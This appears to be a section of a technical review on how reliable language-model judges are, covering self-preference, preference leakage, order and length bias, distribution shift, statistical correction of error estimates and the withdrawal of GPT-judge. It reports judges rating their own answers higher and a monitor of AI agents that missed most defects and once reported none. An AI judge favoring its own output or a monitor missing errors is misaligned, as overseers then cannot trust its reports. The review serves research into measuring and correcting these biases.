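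On instructions like the one about commas, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but only two were clearly above 1 after allowing for chance. The ratios were much larger when the judges had to predict whether code would pass a test. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as unrelated models' code. It was right in 97% of its verdicts on code, so it probably made few such mistakes on other models' work, and dividing by a small number can produce a large ratio. Still, the ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of four groups when the researchers compared outputs that were about equally hard to judge.

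In the same study, judges showed significantly more self-preference when they compared two outputs side by side than when they checked one against a list of criteria. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, they showed less self-preference on criteria about accuracy than on criteria about communication or emergency referrals. Both results suggest that claim-by-claim fact-checking is less vulnerable to self-preference than asking which of two answers is better. But GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points more out of 100 on HealthBench than a panel of judges did, even after correcting for its general leniency.

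The newest judges can have a strong preference when they rank whole answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who wrote them. The researchers compared the rank that a judge gave its own answer with the average rank that the other seven judges gave the same answer. The first two columns of figures are calculated from the published results, and the last is the published difference, corrected for the order of the answers:

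| Judge | Average rank it gave its own answers | Average rank from the other judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

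The average difference was 1.22 places. Claude Opus 5 looks less biased than the two GPT models, but this may be because the other judges already ranked its answers near the top, which left little room for a larger difference. Using a different model from the same company as the judge didn't reduce the bias much. Judges ranked their company's two answers 1.27 places higher than other companies' judges did, although this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer.

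These results show that the judges disagreed, but not that any of them got the facts wrong. Accuracy was only one of five criteria, and the physicians hadn't finished checking the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol could in principle have been right about some of its answers when the other seven judges were wrong.

Self-preference seems to be weaker when the judge has a source. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) gave judges the reference answer and found that a model was rarely the only judge to accept its own answer. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Gemini 2.0 Flash checked answers against documents and ranked itself below OpenAI's o3-mini-high, finding unsupported claims in 31 of its own responses and 29 of o3-mini-high's. The other two judges ranked Gemini first. But *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark of long answers based on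 supplied documents, reports that models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than other models' outputs. Some of that gap could reflect real differences in quality.

### Recognition or familiar wording?

Panickssery and colleagues suspected that judges favor their own text because they recognize it. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to change how well each model recognized its own summaries, self-preference rose and fell roughly in proportion.

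*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found a similar link in cases where the judge's own answer was wrong, with a correlation of 0.63 between recognizing an answer and preferring it. But when Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to this kind of test, self-preference disappeared for two of the three judges.

Wataoka and colleagues proposed that familiar wording is the real cause. They measured familiarity with *perplexity*, which is low when a model finds each word of a text easy to predict:

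$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to token $i$. If every token had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity would be 2, and if every probability were 0.1, it would be 10. A model's own text usually has a low perplexity for that model. Most of the judges in the study favored low-perplexity answers more than people did, and the effect was about the same for answers the judge hadn't written. On this account, a judge can favor its own text without recognizing it.

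The evidence for this is incomplete. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't calculate perplexity for GPT-4, the judge with the strongest bias. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was related to recognition and output length, but much less to perplexity.

Telling a judge who wrote a text can itself bias the judge. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose story ingredients from a fixed list, so their choices contained no wording of their own. Without labels, judges showed no overall self-preference once the researchers controlled for the quality of the choices and excluded two judges whose ratings fell on two neighboring scores at least 81% of the time. But judges scored the same choices about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt called them "your own selection" instead of another model's.

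In the medical study, by contrast, showing the models' names reduced self-preference by about 8%. A model may not connect its product name with itself, whereas "your own" is unambiguous. Neither study tested a purely factual task, but leaving authorship out of a fact-checking prompt has no downside.

### Can a fine-tuned grader inherit a preference?

MiniCheck doesn't write answers, so it can't favor its own, but it could learn to favor text that resembles GPT-4's, because GPT-4 wrote or labeled much of MiniCheck's training data.

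This has happened to fine-tuned judges of general answer quality. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained one copy of Mistral 7B on GPT-4's verdicts and explanations and another on GPT-3.5's for the same examples. They tested both on pairs in which GPT-4 had written a deliberately flawed answer and another model had written a better one. The copy trained on GPT-4's verdicts chose the better answer 18.2% of the time, and the other copy did so 26.9% of the time. With a second set of training examples, the figures were 25.3% and 31.4%.

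GPT-4 was otherwise the better teacher, since its copy agreed more with people on ordinary comparisons. Both copies did far worse than guessing on the flawed answers, so most of the problem didn't come from the choice of teacher. A gap remained when the researchers kept only the examples where both teachers gave the same verdict, which suggests that the copies learned part of the preference from the written explanations. A grader trained only on "supported" and "unsupported" labels would avoid that part.

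Prompted judges are also prone to a related problem called *preference leakage*, in which a judge favors a model trained on that judge's output. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the resulting "students."

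The leakage score measures how much each judge raises its own student's win rate above the average from the two judges. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini does. The average is 50%, so the win rate under GPT-4o is 20% above average. If Gemini favors its own student equally, the leakage score is 20%. The GPT-4o and Gemini pair scored 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. The GPT-4o and Llama pair showed almost no leakage, at −0.1% and 1.7%, respectively.

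The judges couldn't reliably identify their students' answers, but a small classifier trained to identify the teacher was right 82% of the time. The students had apparently picked up habits of style that influenced the judges anyway. Leakage was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as math problems, so it may also be weaker in fact-checking.

Neither study tested a grader of factuality, so the closest evidence is indirect. *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (2024) found that detectors trained on one model's errors also worked on other models' errors. It also notes that true and false training examples often differ in style, and that a detector can learn to use this difference as a shortcut. Lin, Yao and colleagues found that their peer-review graders' results changed little when another model inserted the errors. But a grader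 can detect errors well overall and still grade its teacher model's output slightly too leniently.

A small classifier may inherit its teacher model's preference for its own text. To test this directly, researchers could measure how often each classifier wrongly passes unsupported claims written by GPT-4 and by Llama. The original MiniCheck learned from GPT-4 and the Bespoke Labs version from Llama 3.1 405B, so each should pass more of its own teacher's unsupported claims if it inherited the preference. The two versions also differ in size, so a cleaner experiment would train the same small model with each teacher.

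Some fine-tuned graders are built from models that can also write answers. ClearCheck, for example, is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, so it might be swayed by familiar wording in answers from Llama models even if its training labels were perfect.

### Answer order, label order and the place of the evidence

When a judge compares two answers, changing their order can change the verdict. In Panickssery and colleagues' experiments with news summaries, swapping the summaries reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%. These are old models, and many of the summaries were probably close in quality. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports this position bias in judges fine-tuned to compare answers, so fine-tuning doesn't automatically prevent it.

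A judge that grades one answer at a time avoids this problem because there is no second answer. Its verdict can still depend on whether the prompt lists "SUPPORTED" or "UNSUPPORTED" first. Earlier studies cited by Chen and colleagues found that language models' answers to multiple-choice questions can depend on the order of the options.

A bias toward the label listed first would mostly affect borderline claims. Suppose that listing a label first adds 0.4 to its log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. A probability of 45% would rise to 55%, which changes the verdict at the usual 50% threshold, while 95% would rise only to 97%. Users can measure the effect by running the same claims with the labels in both orders. Unlike decision models, a grader like MiniCheck receives no list of labels in its input, so it avoids this bias as well.

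The location of the evidence can affect any judge that reads a long document in a single pass. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) describes models' tendency to overlook information in the middle, but adds that very few long-document datasets have human labels for factuality.

Studies of related tasks differ on how the position of evidence in a document affects models. In *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025), models that had to extract evidence from long texts took too little from the middle, and GPT-4o mini took far too much from near the beginning. *Attribute or Abstain* (2024) found no such pattern on most of its datasets, although the models' answers got worse when the evidence came late in the document. Neither study measured judges' verdicts. A direct test would put the deciding passage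 at the beginning, middle and end of the same document and count how often the verdict changes.

MiniCheck should be less sensitive to where evidence appears in a document because it scores each chunk separately, so moving a chunk from the beginning of a report to the middle doesn't change its score. Position within a chunk could still matter, but the chunks are short.

### Length and style

Longer answers tend to get better ratings. In the medical study, an answer twice as long as another typically ranked 1.3 places higher out of eight, even after adjusting for which model wrote it. For simulated consultations with patients, the difference was between 1.7 and 3 places. Some of this advantage may be deserved, since completeness was one of the criteria and a longer answer can cover more.

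To tell a bias from a reasonable preference, researchers need to know what people would choose. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark in seven languages, measures how much more often a judge prefers the longer answer than human annotators do. Ansari and colleagues also describe an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026) in which long medical answers still received high scores after the researchers paired them with unrelated questions, even though length can't have made those answers more useful.

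A judge that checks individual claims doesn't see the length of the whole answer, so it can't directly reward a long answer, but a claim's style can still affect its verdict. *OffsetBias* (2024) found that some judges could reject a serious error when two answers had similar styles, but sometimes accepted the same error when the wrong answer seemed to give a more concrete reference. It tested both prompted judges, including GPT-4, and fine-tuned ones. This weakness is especially awkward for a fact-checker because chatbots can invent convincing references.

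Visible reasoning can also sway a judge. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that showing the reasoning behind an answer changed the judge's verdicts. This happened whether the judge or another model had written the reasoning, so authorship doesn't seem to be the cause. A developer can remove the reasoning before grading, unless it is also being checked.

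To examine how much simpler clues matter when judges check summaries, Ramprasad and Wallace trained a small classifier to predict human factuality labels from surface features alone, such as how many words a summary shares with its source. They called a summary easy if the classifier got the label right with high confidence, medium if it was right but less confident, and hard otherwise. All the automatic judges did best on the easy summaries. Older judges, including the more elaborate version of SummaC, did much worse on the rest.

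We would expect this if the judges relied on surface features, but it doesn't prove that they did. A summary that copies its source closely is usually supported, so word overlap is a useful clue, and any competent judge should find such summaries easier. MiniCheck's lower scores for sentences with harmless extra negations are more direct evidence of such reliance.

### Swapping, rewriting and panels

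The standard remedy for order bias is to swap the two answers and judge them again. Chen and colleagues counted a pair as a tie if the two runs chose different answers, so neither position had an advantage. But this method doubles the number of judgments and can leave few usable verdicts. It would have turned 58% of GPT-3.5's choices between summaries into ties. It also doesn't correct self-preference. In the medical study, the average difference was still 1.22 places after correcting for the order of the answers.

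Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to have a judge reason before giving its verdict. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning reduced judges' preference for their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues, using a stricter control, found inconsistent effects, and reasoning made self-preference worse in some Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues found no benefit from more reasoning on simple instructions.

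Rewriting answers in a neutral style can remove some of the stylistic clues that sway a judge. In one experiment by Li, Sun and colleagues, having another model rewrite the student models' answers cut the leakage between GPT and Gemini judges from 17.5% to 9.0%. Rewriting is risky for fact-checking, because it can change a fact. Even a faithful rewrite can alter the verdict, as MiniCheck's trouble with negations shows.

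Labeled examples work better where they are available. Li, Sun and colleagues also tested a GPT-4 judge on human-labeled comparisons involving models trained on GPT output, and measured how much more often it wrongly chose the related model than wrongly rejected it. The gap was originally 17.8 points, and 18.3 after a prompt change meant to reduce the bias. Adjusting the scores using a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

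Another remedy is a panel of judges from different companies. FACTS Grounding uses three, partly because the judges are also among the models it ranks. Averaging the judges' scores and combining their rankings with a voting method gave the same final order. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) introduced a second version of the benchmark with the same prompts and newer judges.

Averaging the scores of a panel of judges reduces each judge's bias toward its own company's models but doesn't remove it. Suppose three judges from different companies each add 3 points to their own company's models and score all others fairly. After averaging, each of the three companies has a 1-point advantage. Comparisons among their models are fair, but a fourth company's model is still at a 1-point disadvantage. The fairest panel for ranking a group of models would include no judge related to any of them, which is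 difficult when the group contains every major company's models.

Pombal and colleagues tested a panel of five judges from different model families on simple instructions. The panel's majority verdict was at least as accurate as each member's and showed less self-preference, though some remained. The quality of the judges mattered more than the variety of families. But a panel can do worse than its best member. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, o3-mini-high alone beat the majority vote of three judges on one set of answers to questions, and the developers kept a single judge to save money. Judges from different companies can also make the same errors, which voting won't correct.

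A fine-tuned grader could be a useful addition to such a panel. It costs little to run, and Godbole and Jia found that MiniCheck and GPT-4 Turbo often flag different claims. A grader trained on human labels also has no teacher model to favor.

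## What happens when the texts differ from those a judge was trained or tested on?

A judge's published accuracy describes how it did on one collection of texts, but people usually want to grade others. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the texts that developers trained or tested a judge on and those it later grades. Four things can change:

- the topic or language of the texts
- the model that writes the answers
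- the kinds of error in the answers
- the share of claims that are false

Small graders have performed fairly well on new English documents when the task stayed the same, but some fail badly in other languages. Both small graders and prompted judges tend to do worse on answers from newer models. A change in the share of false claims is easy to overlook, because balanced accuracy can stay the same while the estimated error rate becomes several times too high.

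### When the grading task changes

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, argue that fine-tuning turns a general model into a "task-specific classifier" that can do only the task it was trained on. They ran four published judges, each with 7 or 13 billion parameters, on one another's test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare two answers, Prometheus to score one answer at a time, and Auto-J to do both.

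| Judge | JudgeLM's test (accuracy) | PandaLM's test (accuracy) | Prometheus's test (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 82.4% | 68.2% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM | 66.4% | 69.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J | 77.8% | 72.2% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus | 24.6% | 29.0% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 84.2% | 75.8% | 0.74 |

Judges lost the most accuracy when the format changed. Prometheus was 25% accurate on JudgeLM's test when it had to choose between two answers, but 54% accurate when it scored each answer separately and software compared the scores. A new dataset did less harm when the format stayed the same, and Auto-J even beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test.

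To support the classifier argument, the researchers trained three new judges on JudgeLM's data: a 7-billion-parameter model that wrote its verdicts, the same model with a classification layer, and a DeBERTa model about 20 times smaller. All three scored between 81% and 83% on JudgeLM's test. Their verdicts were much more similar to each other's than to GPT-4's, so the larger model's general abilities apparently added very little.

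The published judges also responded poorly to new instructions. JudgeLM and PandaLM kept their usual output format when prompted to give an explanation first. Adding worked examples cut JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68% to 41%.

One experiment tested factuality using HaluEval, a set of answers, summaries and dialogues with and without factual errors. Auto-J was right 53% to 63% of the time and GPT-4 72% to 85%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Auto-J did no better when the prompt asked it to look for factual errors than with its original prompt.

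But these judges had learned to rate general quality, and Huang and colleagues didn't test a grader built for factuality, such as MiniCheck. Their results are a reason not to use a general quality judge for fact-checking, but they don't show that a factuality grader fails on new documents.

### New documents and new languages

*MiniCheck* provides better evidence on that point. Its grader nearly matched GPT-4 on ten datasets it hadn't been trained on, which covered news, dialogue, science and healthcare. Both judges did worst on ExpertQA and best on REVEAL, and the gap between those datasets was similar for each judge, so the choice of text affected the prompted judge about as much as the trained one.

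In all ten datasets, though, the task was to decide whether an English document supports an English claim. MiniCheck's developers trained it only on English and couldn't test it in other languages because they knew of no suitable human-labeled dataset. MiniCheck later fell behind larger models on claims that take several steps to check.

*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) tested some larger changes. ARES evaluates systems that retrieve documents and answer questions from them. A language model writes questions and answers based on the documents, including deliberately wrong answers, and the developers fine-tune small DeBERTa judges on these examples. Judges trained on one set of questions about Wikipedia could still rank systems well when the questions, the documents or both came from other English datasets.

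The same judges failed when the researchers switched to other languages, to computer code, or to tasks such as extracting names. Their rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.33, 0.28 and 0.38, respectively. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order, so 0.33 means about two-thirds of the pairs were in the right order. The researchers considered anything above 0.9 a success. These tests checked how well the judges assessed whether documents and answers were relevant, not whether the documents supported the answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about factuality.

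For truthfulness, there is a direct test in five languages. Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Knows No Language*, had professionals translate TruthfulQA into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. They then compared several fine-tuned judges with human labels on 400 answers in each language. The table shows Cohen's kappa:

| Judge | Training data | English | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque |
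|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | English | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | English | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 2 9B | English and machine translations | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The Llama 2 judge, an existing replacement for GPT-judge, was nearly useless in Basque, although its English score showed no problem. With only English training data, Gemma 2 scored 0.28 higher in Basque than Llama 2, and adding translated examples raised its score by another 0.12. A developer can therefore improve a small judge considerably by choosing a base model that already handles the language well, and can use machine translation to add training data cheaply.

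The answers came from Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which didn't exist when Lin and colleagues collected the original training data. The English scores suggest that a truthfulness judge can assess answers from models that weren't in its training data. But the questions were the same ones the judges had trained on, so these results don't conflict with the warning that TruthfulQA's judge isn't suitable for other questions.

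### New models writing the answers

Judges did much worse on summaries from newer systems in AggreFact, the predecessor of *MiniCheck*'s benchmark. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) combined nine human-labeled datasets and grouped the summaries by the type of system that wrote them. The oldest systems predate the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The newest were fine-tuned models such as BART and T5, which are now old too.

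The table shows balanced accuracy on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. QAFactEval is a trained detector based on generating and answering questions about the text:

| Judge | Oldest systems | Early transformers | Newest systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 |
| SummaC, more elaborate version | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 |
| ChatGPT, yes or no | 74.3 | 64.5 | 66.2 |
| ChatGPT, score from 0 to 100 | 71.0 | 63.6 | 48.0 |

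All nine judges in the study did worse on the newest summaries than on the oldest. The five trained detectors lost 10 points on average, and the four ChatGPT prompts lost 16. ChatGPT wasn't trained for this task, so overfitting to old summaries can't explain its loss. Tang and colleagues suggest that the older summarizers made more obvious mistakes, such as repetition.

These older summaries made up 70% of the test set, so an overall average would have mostly measured how well judges caught outdated mistakes. On XSum, a set of very short news summaries, however, six of the eight judges with results for both groups did better on summaries from the newest systems than on those from the oldest.

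The researchers also tuned thresholds separately for each dataset and type of system. The best thresholds were higher for the CNN and Daily Mail summaries than for XSum, whose summaries reword their articles more. Someone who used one threshold for both would probably get worse results than those in the table.

Judges may struggle with newer answers because those answers are harder or because they are unfamiliar. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, can partly separate these two explanations. They trained judges on pairs of answers to difficult math problems, with one right and one wrong answer from the same model in each pair. A judge got credit only if it chose the right answer in both orders, so guessing would score 25%.

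They collected one set of answers from older, weaker models and another from newer, stronger ones. These are the results for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model:

| Judge | Older models' answers, familiar questions | Older models' answers, new questions | Newer models' answers, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 41.0% | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| Trained on older models' answers | 76.9% | 71.4% | 65.2% |
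| Trained on newer models' answers | 75.7% | 68.5% | 71.1% |

On new questions, the judge trained on older models' answers was 6.2 points less accurate on newer models' answers than on older ones. The prompted version's accuracy fell by 2.7 points, so the newer answers were probably somewhat harder to judge. But retraining on newer answers brought accuracy on them back up to 71.1%, almost exactly what the first judge had scored on older answers, so much of the first judge's drop was due to unfamiliar answers.

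The results also help explain why GPT-judge, TruthfulQA's judge, may not work elsewhere. The judge trained on older answers lost 5.5 points when the questions were new. The prompted version lost only 0.2, so the new questions can't have been much harder. The trained judge must have learned something about the questions in its training data, and GPT-judge may have done the same.

Even with these losses, the trained judge beat the prompted one by 27 points on new questions and newer answers. The losses from newer writers were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge questions, where no trained judge lost more than 1.8 points. Singh and colleagues studied choices between two answers, so the effects may differ in size when judges check claims against documents.

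In more recent results from Liu and colleagues on RAGTruth, which tests grounded factuality, Decider did far worse on responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than on those from Llama 2, while GPT-6 Sol did about equally well on both groups.

### New kinds of error

A judge's miss rate is an average over the errors in its test set, and some errors are much easier to find than others. In RAGTruth, annotators marked each conflict with the source as evident or subtle. Decider caught 71% of the responses with an evident conflict and 42% of those with only subtle ones. GPT-6 Sol caught 95% and 78%, respectively.

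Only 77 of the 943 flawed responses had nothing but subtle conflicts. If half of a newer model's flawed responses were like this, Decider's overall miss rate would rise from 31.5% to about 44%, and GPT-6 Sol's from 5.9% to about 14%, even though neither judge had changed.

The same thing happens when judges have no source to check against. On FAVABench, Decider caught 67% of the responses with invented facts but only 35% of those with subjective or unverifiable claims. GPT-6 Sol caught 71% and 54%, respectively. Users can give a prompted judge a better definition of the error, but Liu and colleagues had already included unverifiable claims and exaggerations in their instructions.

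### A new share of false claims

Suppose now that the judges and the kinds of error stay the same, but errors become rarer. Decider and GPT-6 Sol tied at about 82.7% balanced accuracy on source conflicts, with the error rates given earlier for decision models. About 35% of the responses in that test contained a conflict. If a better model wrote 1,000 responses and only 100 had conflicts, the judges would do this:

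- Decider would catch 68.5% of the 100 flawed responses and wrongly flag 3.2% of the 900 sound ones, for about 97 flags in all.
- GPT-6 Sol would catch 94.1% of the flawed responses and wrongly flag 28.8% of the sound ones, for about 353 flags.

The measured error rate would therefore be 9.7% with Decider and 35.3% with GPT-6 Sol, although the two judges have the same balanced accuracy and it hasn't changed. The share of flags that are correct would also fall, from 92% to 70% for Decider and from 64% to 27% for GPT-6 Sol.

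Decider's estimate is nearly perfect here, but only by luck. Misses lower the estimate and false alarms raise it, and Decider's misses and false alarms cancel out when about 9.2% of responses have conflicts. If the true rate were 2%, Decider's estimate would be 4.5%, and if the true rate were 35%, the estimate would be only 26%.

Comparisons between models are more reliable. If another model had conflicts in 20% of its responses, Decider would report 16.3% and GPT-6 Sol would report 41.9%. Both judges would rank the two models correctly, but they would report the 10-point gap between the models as 6.5 points.

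### Correcting the estimate

If a judge's error rates are known, they can be used to recover the true rate. Let $T$ be the true share of false answers, $F$ the share that the judge flags, $m$ its miss rate and $f$ its false-alarm rate. The judge flags the false answers it doesn't miss, plus some of the sound ones:

$$F = T(1-m) + (1-T)f$$

Collecting the terms that contain $T$ gives

$$F = f + T(1-m-f)$$

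and solving for $T$ gives

$$T = \frac{F-f}{1-m-f}$$

For Decider, this is (0.097 − 0.032) / (1 − 0.315 − 0.032), or 10%. For GPT-6 Sol, it is (0.353 − 0.288) / (1 − 0.059 − 0.288), which is also 10%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges, using human-labeled examples to estimate the two error rates.

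The denominator measures how informative the judge's verdicts are about the true rate. It equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so it is 0.65 for these two judges and zero for a coin toss. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states explicitly that the method doesn't apply when the denominator is zero, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when it is small. Decider's balanced accuracy on the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responses in RAGTruth was 54%, which gives a denominator of only 0.08. An error of one point in the flagged rate would then change the corrected rate by about 12 points.

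Correcting for a judge's error rates is also unreliable when those rates are estimated from few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used the correction in an audit of whether recommended items were in a catalog. For a film catalog, one of the judge's error rates was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 labeled examples for each of two groups of responses. The correction reduced the difference between the groups from 11.3 points to 3.2, but the uncertainty range ran from −14.6 to 19.7, so it was unclear which group had the higher rate.

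The correction also can't estimate how many errors a judge missed if the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a prompted judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions and caught only about 20% of known defect patterns. On one set of conversations, it reported no defects at all. With a false-alarm rate of zero, the formula would give a true rate of zero, and with any higher false-alarm rate it would give a negative number. A report of no errors from such a judge is therefore almost no evidence of how many there are.

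### When the error rates change too

The formula allows the share of false answers to change, but assumes that the judge's miss and false-alarm rates stay the same. New languages, writers and kinds of error can all break this assumption. The two datasets of false facts that Liu and colleagues used show how badly the correction can then go wrong. These are Decider's error rates:

| Dataset | Misses | False alarms | True share with false facts |
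|---|---|---|---|
| FAVABench (chatbots' own errors) | 28% | 42% | 59% |
| HADTest (mostly sound answers, with planted errors) | 41% | 6% | 10% |

Decider flags about 60% of the FAVABench responses, which happens to be very close to the true share. Correcting this figure with Decider's error rates on HADTest would give (0.60 − 0.06) / (1 − 0.41 − 0.06), or about 102%. On HADTest, Decider flags about 11%, and correcting that figure with its FAVABench error rates would give about −103%.

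Smaller shifts can produce a corrected rate that is wrong but plausible, which is harder to notice than an impossible one. In the example with 10% conflicts, five extra points of false alarms would raise the corrected rate to about 17%, while five extra points of misses would lower it only to about 9.2%. False alarms matter more because most of the responses are sound. It is therefore especially important to check how often the judge flags a new model's correct answers before applying a correction to that model.

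When a judge is applied to new texts, more labels from the old ones only give a more precise estimate of error rates that may no longer apply, as *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* also points out.

### Labeling a fresh sample

The remedy is to have people label a random sample of the new answers. ARES combines such labels with the judge's verdicts using a method called *prediction-powered inference*. In its simplest form, the estimate is

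$$T = H_s + (F_{\text{all}} - F_s)$$

where $H_s$ is the share of the sample that people call false, $F_s$ is the share of the sample that the judge flags, and $F_{\text{all}}$ is the share of all the answers that it flags. Suppose people find that 11% of a sample is false, and the judge flags 37% of the sample but 35.3% of all the answers. The sample probably contains slightly too many false or suspicious-looking answers, so the estimate falls from 11% to 9.3%.

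This method doesn't need the judge's old error rates, because the judge should make each kind of mistake about as often in the random sample of new texts as in the rest of them.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested ARES on human-labeled answers from two datasets, with 200 labels for each. On Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations, its judge was right only 62.5% of the time, but ARES estimated that 47.8% of the answers were faithful to their source, and the true figure was 45.8%. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the estimate was 83.5% and the true figure was 85.9%.

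These two estimates are too few to show that the judge improved accuracy. Even without a judge, an average of 200 random human labels would typically be off by about 3.5 points on the first dataset and 2.5 on the second.

ARES has stronger evidence from a test ranking nine artificial systems, although the judges in that test checked relevance. With 300 labels in total, its rankings were better on average than those from 150 labels per system, or 1,350 in total. The researchers tried between 25 and 400 labels and found that ARES needed at least 150. Labels from GPT-4 worked less well than human ones.

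How much a judge helps depends on the kind of mistakes it makes. With 200 labels and a true error rate of 10%, an estimate from human labels alone would typically be off by 2.1 points. Adding Decider's verdicts on a very large set of answers would reduce this to 1.7 points, if its error rates were the same as on RAGTruth. Adding GPT-6 Sol's verdicts would increase it to 3.2 points, because the number of false alarms in a small sample varies so much. A refinement called PPI++, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also examines, multiplies the judge's adjustment by a weight chosen to reduce this variation. With the best weight, adding GPT-6 Sol's verdicts would reduce the typical error to about 1.9 points.

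The labeled texts have to come from the model whose error rate is being estimated. GPT-6 Sol's estimate is about 17 points too high for a model with a true error rate of 35%, but 25 points too high for one with a true rate of 10%. Adjusting the second model's estimate with labels from the first would give about 19% instead of 10%. ARES reused one set of labels for all nine of its systems, which worked well for ranking them, but accurate error rates require a separate labeled sample for each model.

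## Will the same judge give the same verdict next year?

A judge can reverse its verdict on the same answer for three reasons. Its output may vary from one run to the next, the company that hosts it may change the model without changing its name, or the company may withdraw the model. Keeping a copy of the judge's weights (the values of its parameters) rules out silent changes and withdrawal, whether the judge is a small grader or a large prompted model. Run-to-run variation is harder to remove, but it usually affects individual verdicts much more than overall scores.

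### How GPT-judge disappeared

GPT-judge, the grader for TruthfulQA, was small, but it was fine-tuned from OpenAI's Curie model and ran only on OpenAI's computers. In August 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut down its original fine-tuning service and every model customers had made with it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the shutdown date as January 4, 2024. According to the page for allenai's replacement, Curie was already gone by February 8, 2024.

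OpenAI told customers to fine-tune replacements on newer models and suggested davinci-002 to replace Curie. It ended new fine-tuning on davinci-002 in October 2024 and scheduled the existing fine-tuned versions to shut down on October 23, 2026. A team that followed the advice would have lost its judge twice in under three years.

Lin and colleagues had published GPT-judge's training data, so other researchers could train their own copies, and some did long before the shutdown. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) reports training a copy through OpenAI's service with the default settings. *LLaMA* (2023) also reports scores from "specially trained models" on that service, and compares them with GPT-3 scores from an earlier paper. The smallest LLaMA model was truthful on 33% of questions and the smallest GPT-3 on 31%. If the two papers used different copies of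 the judge, a gap that small could come from the judges.

Two open replacements are now available. One, from allenai, is built on Llama 2 7B, and Calvo Figueras and colleagues describe its results as similar to the original's. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the other, based on Llama 3 8B, on the TruthfulQA data because they needed a judge for their experiments in *Putting People in LLMs' Shoes* after OpenAI withdrew Curie. They report 93% accuracy for truthfulness and 94% for informativeness, in the same range as the 90–96% that Lin and colleagues reported for GPT-judge.

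Judges with similar accuracy can make opposite mistakes, as Decider and GPT-6 Sol did, so their scores aren't interchangeable. If 600 of 1,000 answers are true, a judge that is 93% accurate could report anywhere from 53% to 67% of them as true.

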